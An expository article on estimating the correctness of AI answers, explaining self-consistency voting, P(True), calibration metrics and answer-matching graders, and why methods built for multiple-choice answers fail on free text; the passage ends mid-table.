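# Estimating whether a free-form AI answer is correct, and why methods built for fixed answer formats do not carry over

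## What a correctness estimator does, and how it works on fixed-format answers

A correctness estimator scores how likely an AI model's answer is to be right when no answer key is available. The model is usually a large language model, which writes an answer one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Because the draw is partly random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so users need another way to tell which answers to believe.

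How hard that is depends on the form of the answer. Many tests ask for an option letter or a number, which a program can compare exactly and count how often each appears. But two correct explanations, computer programs, proofs or pieces of medical advice may have hardly a word in common. Researchers developed several of the standard estimation methods on letters and numbers.

Formally, the task is to estimate P(correct | question, answer). *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition but separates the model's full response from the answer inside it, and conditions on both. A probability is ideal, but for some purposes a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones is enough. People use such scores to make a system abstain when it is likely to be wrong, to choose among candidate answers, to send doubtful cases to a person, and to reward a model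 in training.

### The estimator and the grader

To test an estimator, a researcher needs a grader, meaning whatever labels each answer right or wrong. The grader can use the reference answer or run the official tests, but the estimator is not allowed to do either. The grader is needed only for this test, after which the estimator scores answers that nobody has graded. Papers on confidence often call the grader a "correctness function", as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) does.

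A single project may need several graders. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes four: exact string matching, a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a language model that is given the reference answer and outputs yes or no, and, for code, the tests supplied with each problem.

The estimator and the grader should not share the same mistakes. Suppose an estimator gives longer answers higher scores, and the grader also tends to pass long answers that are wrong. The estimator then looks more accurate than it is, because its high scores match the grader's errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) uses exact-match grading to avoid this problem, since a rule that compares only final numbers or letters is not affected by answer length.

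### Extract, normalise, compare, count

With fixed-format answers, a program must first extract the answer from the reasoning that usually surrounds it. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives its full extraction rules for multiple-choice questions. The program looks for an option letter at the start followed by punctuation, or for an explicit marker such as "C)". If it finds neither, it accepts a letter that is alone on the first line. Of 345,600 responses, the first two patterns matched 94.1% and the fallback matched 4.3%. The remaining 1.5% had no option to extract and counted as wrong.

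*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic answer checkers, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Althoubi found a related problem when one model appeared to give 20 distinct answers on a test with four options. After he removed the responses that matched no option, exactly four distinct answers remained.

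The program then normalises the answers by stripping currency signs and thousands separators, turning 42.0 into 42, and putting letters in one case. After that, it can compare two answers by checking whether they are equal.

Equality makes counting possible, and counting gives the best-known estimator for this format. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, put the same question to a model many times, let it reason its way to an answer each time, and kept the most common final answer:

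$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the answer extracted from sample *i*, and the indicator is 1 when that answer equals *a* and 0 otherwise. The vote is based on the idea that different sound lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer tracked accuracy, and suggested using that share as a measure of uncertainty, which meant the vote could score answers as well as pick them.

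Suppose a model is sampled ten times on a question whose answer is a whole number. Six samples give 42, two give 40, one gives 44 and one gives 24. The vote picks 42, with a share of 6/10 = 0.6. If one of the six had been written as "42.0" and the normaliser had not converted it to 42, the share would have dropped to 0.5 even though the model had given the same answers. The right answer can also win without a majority, for example with three votes out of ten if no wrong answer gets more than two.

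Wang and colleagues stated that the vote applies only where final answers come from a fixed set. They wrote that extending it to open text would require some measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. Universal self-consistency, a later variant, uses a language model to make that comparison.

Multiple-choice questions allow a score that takes less compute because it needs no repeated sampling. The model answers with a single letter, so the score can be calculated from the probability it assigns to each letter just before it writes one. If A, B, C and D get 0.06, 0.54, 0.18 and 0.12, and irrelevant tokens get the other 0.10, dividing B's probability by the four letters' total of 0.90 gives B a score of 0.6. Some commercial services do not return token probabilities, so this method cannot be used with them.

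### Why a share of 0.6 is not yet a 60% chance

The vote share estimates the probability that one more sample from the same model would also say 42, not the probability that 42 is right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define self-consistency this way and state that it "is not a correctness probability". With ten samples, the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15. A thousand samples would make it precise but still wouldn't show whether 42 is right, because a model that misreads the question the same way every time gets a share of 1.0.

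The number of possible answers also affects how much agreement arises by chance. With four options, the leading answer always has at least a quarter of the vote, even if the model guesses at random, whereas random guesses among a thousand integers would rarely match.

The share of samples that agree on an answer can differ widely from the probability that the answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed in about three quarters of cases. In those cases, the majority answer was right only 52% of the time. At the same level of agreement, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was right 72% of the time. A weakness of the study is that the course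 runs did not record exact model versions. However, in a small rerun with known versions, gpt-4.1 again agreed with itself more than gpt-4.1-mini did and was no more accurate.

Part of the agreement was unrelated to content. When Ding shuffled the options, the mini model's majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, though on only 48 questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, on hard science problems, a small Llama model was less accurate where its samples agreed most (28.6%) than where they agreed least.

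The vote depends on wrong answers differing from one another, and Althoubi measured how often they match. His collision index is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from the samples for one question, are the same. In the example above, if 42 is right, the wrong answers are 40, 40, 44 and 24. They form six pairs, one of which matches, so the index is 1/6. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the index in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. Reasoning also made the models err less often, and he found no clear overall loss from voting. But the remaining errors were harder to tell from correct answers by their share of the votes.

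### Ranking and calibration

A test of an estimator has to distinguish between how well it scores right answers above wrong ones and how accurate its scores are as probabilities. Three measures are common, and all of them can be computed by hand with only five answers.

| Answer | Right? | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 3 | no | 0.6 | 0.96 |
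| 4 | yes | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 5 | no | 0.3 | 0.95 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Three right and two wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. Estimator A orders every pair correctly except answers 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

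**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures the gap between scores and observed accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap between the mean score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Splitting A's scores at 0.5 gives two bins. The upper bin has a mean score of 0.77 and two-thirds of its answers are right, a gap of 0.10. The lower bin has a mean score of 0.35 and half its answers are right, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. With so few answers, the result depends heavily on the choice of bins. A's ECE would be 0 with a single bin and 0.36 with one bin per answer. Zollo and colleagues use twelve bins of equal size and others use ten, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

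The **Brier score** is the mean squared gap between the score and the label, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

For A this is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.172. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

Estimator B ranks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Its scores average 0.97 on answers that are right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0.37, and its Brier score is 0.365. B is the better choice for someone who wants the best three answers out of five, because its top three are all right, while A's include the wrong answer 3. But B's score for answer 3 would badly mislead someone who wants to know the risk of acting on that answer. An estimator that gives every answer 0.6, the base rate, fails in the opposite way, with an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

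The same split appears in real systems. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to predict correctness from the internal state of a small Gemma model, mostly on questions whose answers appear in a given passage. It had the best AUROC of the methods they compared, 0.88, but its scores were too low, which gave it an ECE of 0.22. Asking the model to state its own confidence gave a much better ECE, 0.07, but an AUROC of 0.57, barely above chance, so a buyer who looked only at calibration error would have picked the wrong method.

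Their analysis also shows why the classifier's fault is easier to fix. The Brier score is the calibration error, minus a term for how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the classifier that is roughly 0.07 − 0.064 + 0.154, or 0.16, which is no better than using the base rate as the score for every answer. Alves and Vermeersch then applied Platt scaling, which passes every score through one S-shaped curve fitted to graded answers. The ECE fell to 0.006 and the Brier score to 0.09. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC did not change, and no such curve can fix a score that ranks answers badly.

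The vote share's record on these measures looks mixed. Zollo and colleagues computed it from 100 samples per question for small open reasoning models, over 36 pairings of model and dataset. The average AUROC was 0.84, and the ECE was 0.04 on mathematics and 0.14 on question answering. Ding's ECE for gpt-4.1 on GPQA was 0.41. The share can be close to a probability on one set of questions and far off on another, and finding out which requires graded answers from the same model on similar questions.

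### Option letters, and turning open questions into true-or-false ones

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of option-letter probabilities. The researchers, working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, listed lettered options in the prompt and had the model answer with the letter alone. In that format, the probabilities the largest models gave to options were a good match for how often those options were correct. This held across a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

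Calibration depended heavily on the answer format. It got worse when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibrated probabilities if the model could not see the options first, because its probability would then be split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. With "none of the above" included, the model has to judge each option on its own instead of only comparing the listed options with each other.

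The researchers also tested models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further round of training that rewards responses people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated at first, but flattening their probabilities by a fixed amount, the same for every test, largely corrected this. The results show that option letters can yield calibrated probabilities, but they come from models several generations old and don't establish that any model in use now is calibrated.

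To handle open questions, Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to (A), which they named P(True), is still the probability of an option letter, however long the proposed answer is. They first tried this on right and wrong options from existing tests, and the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

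The model then judged its own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks, which was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and written-out solutions. For the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers in general.

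Changing the question gave the estimator a fixed format, but the grader still had to determine whether each open answer was right. For the trivia questions, Kadavath and colleagues graded answers by string comparison.

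## What breaks when the answer is free text

String comparison was workable for Kadavath and colleagues' trivia questions because a trivia answer is usually a name or a date. Neither it nor the rest of the fixed-format method would work for a paragraph. The method assumes that equivalent answers are worded the same way, that a model repeats its answer when it is sure, and that a text's probability reflects how likely its content is to be right. It also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, and that listing the options does not change the task. All five assumptions fail for free text, and the first is already unreliable for mathematics.

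### Equal answers that look different

The recipe's grader compares each answer with the reference answer, and its vote compares the samples with each other. Both can use the same rules, so mistakes found in graders may also affect votes. For example, a rule that compares strings treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and does the same with 42 and 42.0.

Two audits, both reported in *Checking the Checkers*, measured how often rule-based checkers make this kind of mistake in mathematics. In the first, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), a program rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a checker error, and nobody has to review it by hand. Four checker configurations accepted 53.8%, 79.9%, 87.3% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures come from the Math-Verify library, set to read either plain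 expressions or LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. The two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answer pairs.

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. In the LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of them, and a full stop after an expression could be enough to get it rejected. The checker that accepted 87.3% of equivalent rewrites returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. It also accepted some wrong answers, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. Once the reference answer reached 10,000, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

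Xin's program added stray newlines more often than models do, so these percentages don't measure how often checkers reject right answers in practice. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, so the four figures come from somewhat different sets. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%.

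The second audit, *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), used real model output. A small reasoning model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Among the responses with a clearly marked final answer, Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000. Two language models then compared each rejected response with the reference answer, and Xu and colleagues counted it as correct only if both models judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

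The 38.5% is a share of the checker's rejections, although the paper's abstract loosely describes it as a share of model responses. Of the about one million responses, fewer than one in ten were correct answers that the checker rejected. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

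Right answers are much harder to recognise when their form is complicated. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran three rule-based checkers on 750 responses to 250 problems collected by Xu and colleagues. The checkers recognised 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the right answers. One had trouble with answers that differed only in order, such as a list and a set with the same members. All three accepted at most 1.6% of wrong answers. The problems were chosen for being hard to check, so these figures apply to difficult cases.

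Better rules can handle full stops and newlines, but they help less as answers come closer to ordinary language. According to *Checking the Checkers*, on average rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

Prose and programs have no standard form that a normaliser could convert them to. One program may add up a list with a loop and another with a built-in function, so they do the same thing with almost no text in common. Wrong answers can also look almost the same as right ones. Changing "<" to "<=" in a program or formula adds one character and can make a right answer wrong, and "take this with alcohol" and "do not take this with alcohol" are nearly identical strings with opposite meanings. Free text therefore needs an equivalence test that compares what answers mean or do, not how similar their wording is. The test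 also has to suit the kind of answer. Language-inference models, which predict whether one sentence follows from another, can compare prose but fail on code.

### Ten sentences, ten different answers

In the earlier example, 42 won with six votes out of ten, against two for 40 and one each for 44 and 24. Now suppose the model writes a different sentence each time, such as "The total is 42", "She needs 42 tiles", or "That makes forty-two in all". Each sentence gets one vote out of ten, so its score is a vote share of 0.1, whether its answer is 42 or 24. If this happens on every question, all the answers have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

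The model is as consistent as before, but counting identical strings no longer detects this consistency. In this example, a program could still extract the numbers, but an explanation or code may contain nothing to extract. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason majority voting is hard to use for code and personalised dialogue. Its method scores each candidate separately.

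The other option is to sort the samples into groups of equal meaning and count the samples in each. Semantic entropy uses such groups to measure how widely the samples spread across different meanings. But the counts are only as good as the test for equal meaning, and changing the test can change the leading answer's share even when the samples stay the same. If the test is too strict and splits the six right sentences into groups of four and two, the share drops from 0.6 to 0.4. If it is too lax and treats "forty-two" and "about forty" as the same, the two samples that gave 40 may join the group and raise the share to 0.8.

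Long answers cause a problem that even a perfect equivalence test would not solve. Two good explanations of why a bridge collapsed might give the same main cause but different contributing factors, so strictly speaking they do not mean the same thing. Ten such explanations could again form ten groups, even though the main cause is the same in all of them.

### The probability of a sentence

A free-text answer has no single option letter whose probability one can look up. As Kadavath and colleagues expected, paraphrases of the same answer split its probability. The probability that the model answers "42" is the sum of the probabilities of every sentence that means 42, and nobody can list all those sentences.

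Paraphrasing can even make a wrong answer the most probable string. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to sentences that mean 42, spread evenly over 30 wordings, and the other 10% to a single wording of a wrong answer. Each correct sentence has a probability of 0.90/30 = 0.03, while the wrong one has 0.10. Picking the most probable sentence would give the wrong answer, although a random sample from the model would be right 90% of the time.

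Length lowers the probability as well. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, a 50-token answer 0.36, and a 200-token answer 0.018. A short answer can therefore score much higher than a long one even when its tokens are less probable. Five tokens at 0.90 each give 0.59, more than thirty times the score of the 200-token answer.

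Length-normalised scores average over the tokens, which corrects for length but not for paraphrase. They still measure how predictable the wording is, and a predictably worded answer can be false. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) avoided token probabilities partly because these describe single tokens and not whole sentences, and instead asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5.

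### Answers that are partly right

A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so it can be given the label of 1 or 0 that the AUROC, the calibration error and the Brier score need in their usual form. Free text often fits neither label. A model asked for the capital of Australia may reply "Canberra, the country's largest city", which answers the question correctly but adds a false claim. A model asked about a medicine may list three side effects accurately but leave out the dangerous one, so a patient who relied on the answer could be harmed even though every sentence in it is true.

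One task in SciPredict, a set of 405 tasks in which models predict the results of real experiments, concerns mice that have learned to fear a place where they received shocks. The model must predict how switching certain dopamine inputs on or off in two parts of the amygdala affects how quickly the mice lose that fear and how well they remember that the place is safe. The experts' marking guide has seven criteria. Four cover the rear part, two cover activation in the front part, and one covers inhibition there. A model that got everything right except activation in the front part would meet five of the seven.

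Whether that answer counts as correct depends on the pass mark. It fails if the grader requires all seven criteria, passes if a majority is enough, and scores 0.71 if the grader gives partial credit. Changing the pass mark changes the base rate and every calibration figure, even if the answers stay the same.

A score of 0.7 is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean a 70% chance that the whole answer is right, or that about 70% of its claims are. Anyone who builds or buys an estimator needs to know which one it predicts, because the two can differ widely. If each of seven claims has a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. A score of 0.95 for this answer would be well calibrated for single claims but badly overconfident for the answer as a whole.

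Tao and colleagues see a similar problem in training, where a 0-or-1 score gives a nearly correct solution the same reward as a worthless one.

### What the options were contributing

A list of options includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The model can also rule out the other options, and sometimes it can pick the right one without seeing the question. The list also raises the accuracy of random guessing, which is 20% with five options and close to zero with free-form answers.

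*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect. The study tested six chatbots with web search on questions about that day's BBC stories in six languages. Most of the study used five options per question, but for the questions from one day, 6 April 2026, the chatbots answered both with and without the options. Three language models graded the free-text answers against the reference answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them.

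Over 850 paired items, the chatbots' accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered only 100 of the questions, and by 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats. Each item is one chatbot's answer to one question, so the trial used only about 150 different questions, all from a single day.

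Guessing explains only part of the gap. A chatbot that knew the answer to 71% of the questions and guessed blindly among five options on the rest would score 0.71 + 0.29/5, or about 77%. The remaining ten points must come from something else. The options may have helped the chatbots eliminate wrong answers or search for the right facts, and the graders may have been stricter with free responses than a program is with letters. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations.

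The identical ranking is reassuring for someone who only wants to know which chatbot is best, but an estimator has to judge individual answers. Scores averaging 0.87 would match the overall accuracy on the multiple-choice version but would be about 16 points too high on the free responses.

Sehwag and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested 15 models on SciPredict. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice, 32% ask for free text and 28% ask for a number. Accuracy was generally highest on the multiple-choice tasks, lower on free text and lowest on numbers. Because tasks in different formats may not be equally difficult, the researchers also rewrote the multiple-choice tasks as free-text questions about the same experiments, and accuracy fell for almost every model family. The low scores on numbers show that answers that are easy to check can still be hard to produce.

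The models' confidence ratings were of little use, because the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whether they reported high or low confidence. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model when given no background material, was right on 25% of the tasks but rated its confidence at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Human experts were right on 20% and rated their confidence at 3.0 on average.

The experts were much better than the models at telling which predictions to trust. They also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models also did better on the tasks that the experts considered feasible, so the experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. These calibration results show that a model's rating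 from 1 to 5 isn't necessarily useful, but they combine the three formats, so they can't show that free text made the ratings worse.

Both studies used models that newer ones now outperform. In the news trial, the stronger chatbots tended to lose less accuracy when they had no answer options to choose from, so the gap may be smaller today.

### Why not ask for a final answer in a box?

Fixed-format methods still apply if the prompt tells the model to reason freely and then put a short final answer in a box. A program can then extract that answer.

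This works well when the question has a short result that settles it, such as a number, a date, a name or a choice between known alternatives. Much of mathematics and many factual questions are like this, and for them a box is usually the easiest solution. Even then, the box helps more with finding the answer than with comparing it. In Xu and colleagues' audit, all 226,000 rejected responses had a box, yet 38.5% of them were correct. The checker also has to extract the answer from the box. Some checkers do not include this step, which is why acceptance rates for boxed answers in Xin's audit ranged from 0% to 75.1%.

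Other tasks have no short result that contains the part the user needs to be right. If the task is to prove a given statement, every attempt ends with that statement. Ten boxed conclusions would be identical and the vote share would be 1.0, even if all ten proofs were wrong. For a program, one could box its output on one input, but that checks only one case out of many. Reducing medical advice to "see a doctor: yes" leaves out how urgently, what to do until then and which medicines to avoid.

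Xu and colleagues note that developers often drop hard-to-check problems from both training and testing. They also found that models trained on easily checked questions did poorly on the others. By the same logic, an estimator's good results on fixed-format answers are weak evidence of how it will do on proofs or advice.

The table lists the five assumptions, together with the one behind the boxed answer, and the kind of repair that each calls for.

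| Assumption | How it fails on free text | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal answers look equal | Right answers can share a meaning or a function but almost no wording | An equivalence test suited to the format, such as a judge for prose or test inputs for programs |
| A model that is sure repeats itself | Ten wordings of the answers each get a share of 0.1 | Group the samples by meaning or behaviour before counting |
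| The probability of the text reflects whether the answer is right | Paraphrases split the probability, and every extra token lowers it | Correct for length, ask the model whether the answer is true, or train a separate predictor |
| Every answer is right or wrong | Answers can be partly right, incomplete, or right with a false aside | Score claims or steps separately, or fix the pass mark in advance |
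| Listing the options does not change the task | Options supply information and a chance level | Test and recalibrate the estimator on graded free-form answers |
| A short final result can stand for the whole answer | Proofs, programs and advice have no such result | Use a box where a short result exists, and otherwise assess the full answer |

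## Labelling free-form answers as right or wrong

Researchers need a set of free-form answers labelled right or wrong before they can test any of these repairs. AUROC, calibration error and the Brier score all compare an estimator's scores with such labels. Platt scaling, which Alves and Vermeersch used to correct their classifier's scores, fits a curve to the labels, and a trained estimator learns from them. A trained estimator also learns the grader's systematic mistakes, and testing it on labels from the same grader will not reveal those mistakes.

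There are four main ways to label free-form answers as right or wrong. Experts can read every answer, which is slow and expensive. People can write a reference answer for each question and have a language model, called a judge, compare new answers with it. A judge can also grade answers without a reference, which is the cheapest method but requires a model with enough knowledge of the subject. Finally, researchers can build each task around an answer chosen beforehand, though such tasks may not resemble what users ask. If the answers are programs, researchers can label them by running a test suite.

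Human labelling takes time even when a reference answer is available. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) spent about a minute labelling each answer to a question from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. At that rate, labelling 1,000 answers twice would take about 33 hours. Writing the reference answers is even more work. For *Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), seven analysts read 33 corporate climate reports and answered 330 questions about them, with page numbers, and two domain experts settled the ambiguous cases.

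### Matching an answer to a reference

Chandak and colleagues begin with a formal statement of what a label should record. A model receives a question *Q* and writes a response *R*. If *A*_Q is the set of all correct answers to *Q*, the grader has to decide whether

$$R \in A_Q$$

If the set contains a single string, a program can compare strings, but for most questions the set is too large to list.

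Multiple-choice tests avoid the difficulty by putting one member of *A*_Q among the options, so the model never has to produce one itself. To measure how well the right option can be identified from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick it without the question. It succeeded 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Some clues are easy to spot, as in a chemistry question where nine of the ten options end in the unit J/K and the right one is just 0. A model that is given the question may not use such clues, so these figures don't show how models get their scores.

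In answer matching, the model answers a question without seeing the answer options. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers agree in the context of the question. The response must contain at least as much information as the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numerical answers match if they differ by less than 1%.

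Chandak and colleagues first compared graders on answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the hardest problems in MATH. They measured agreement with the true labels by Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here *P*ₒ is the share of answers on which the grader and the true labels agree, and *p* and *q* are the shares of answers marked correct by each. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If 70% of the answers are right, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the true labels 70% of the time, but *P*ₑ is 0.745, so π is −0.18.

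| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), matching to the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), matching to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option to which the model gives the highest probability, without listing them | 0.07 |

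A very small model given the reference answer did far better than a model about 400 times its size without it. In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice gave the wrong label, the model being tested had picked the right option but answered the open question wrongly.

Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but a π of only 0.43. Its mistakes on individual answers largely cancelled out in the total. Such labels might be good enough for measuring a model's accuracy, but testing an estimator requires the right label on each answer.

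The true labels in this comparison came from Math-Verify, the rule-based library that did poorly in Xin's audit. It probably made few mistakes on these problems. If it had rejected many right answers, a good matcher would have disagreed with it more often.

No rule can determine whether an answer in ordinary language is correct, so two of the researchers graded four models' responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, about 800 for each benchmark. They also rated whether each question made sense without its options and had only one correct answer. Both found that 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions met these conditions. On those questions, recent matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the two strongest of these judges, DeepSeek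 V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were cases of accepting answers the humans had marked wrong.

The design favours matching in two ways. First, the human graders compared responses with the reference, so a wrong reference would lead both them and the matchers to the wrong grade, and a judge that correctly disagreed with it would be marked wrong. Second, the selection removed questions for which one reference is not enough. An automatic filter had already dropped more than half of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, including many of those in law, history and psychology. The results therefore support matching for questions with one specific answer, and Chandak and colleagues limit their claim to such questions.

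Changing the grading method also changed how the models ranked. Among 17 models, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking when matching replaced multiple choice, while chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The order had stayed the same in Suzgun and colleagues' news trial, so a multiple-choice ranking may or may not hold for free-form answers. Switching between three matchers did not significantly change the ranking. Matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

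### Why matching is usually easier than verifying

A judge without a reference has to decide from its own knowledge whether an answer is correct, while a matcher only has to check whether the answer agrees with a reference. A matcher can often do this even for questions it could not solve. For example, matching "about 2.9 joules per kelvin" to a reference of 2.89 J/K requires no thermodynamics.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. Their verdicts may also get worse as the models they grade improve. *Checking the Checkers* cites *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which the share of wrong answers that such a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

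A judge that scores answers without seeing the answer key is itself a correctness estimator, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(True). A researcher who uses it to grade answers when testing another estimator is therefore comparing two estimators, which might agree only because they make the same mistakes.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), judges graded 300 answers about solar-cell materials twice. They repeated their verdicts 99.7% of the time when given the reference answer and 97.3% of the time when given only the question and the answer. A judge that gets the physics wrong will usually make the same mistake again.

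Verifying an answer is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. If a question asks for an odd number and the reference is 7, a matcher would mark 9 wrong, but anyone can verify it by dividing by two. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in which the shortest path between two given points has a certain length. A program can measure that path quickly. A matcher would need a reference for every graph that qualifies, and would have to work out whether the response has the same structure as one of them, which is the graph isomorphism problem. The researchers call this problem NP-hard, which nobody has proved, but their argument holds as long as it is harder than measuring a path. They also exclude programs, proofs, translations and summaries from answer matching, because these have too many correct versions.

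Some judges also disregard the reference they receive. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a judge that marked 1 January 2023 correct as the date of an American football game and explained that it matched the information provided, although the reference was 24 November 2024. Mistral 7B marked "Hermann Müller" wrong, although that was the reference answer, and gave a made-up reason. Newer judges probably do this less often, but measuring how often requires comparing their verdicts with human labels.

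### When right or wrong is too coarse

The matching prompt that Chandak and colleagues used allows a response to add information to the reference answer, so "Canberra, the country's largest city" matches "Canberra" even though the addition is false. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases by sorting answers into eight classes. The table illustrates the classes with one of the paper's questions, "Name three cities in Europe", and an invented reference answer, "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

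| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| Alternative-correct | Different from the reference but right | Oslo, Vienna and Prague |
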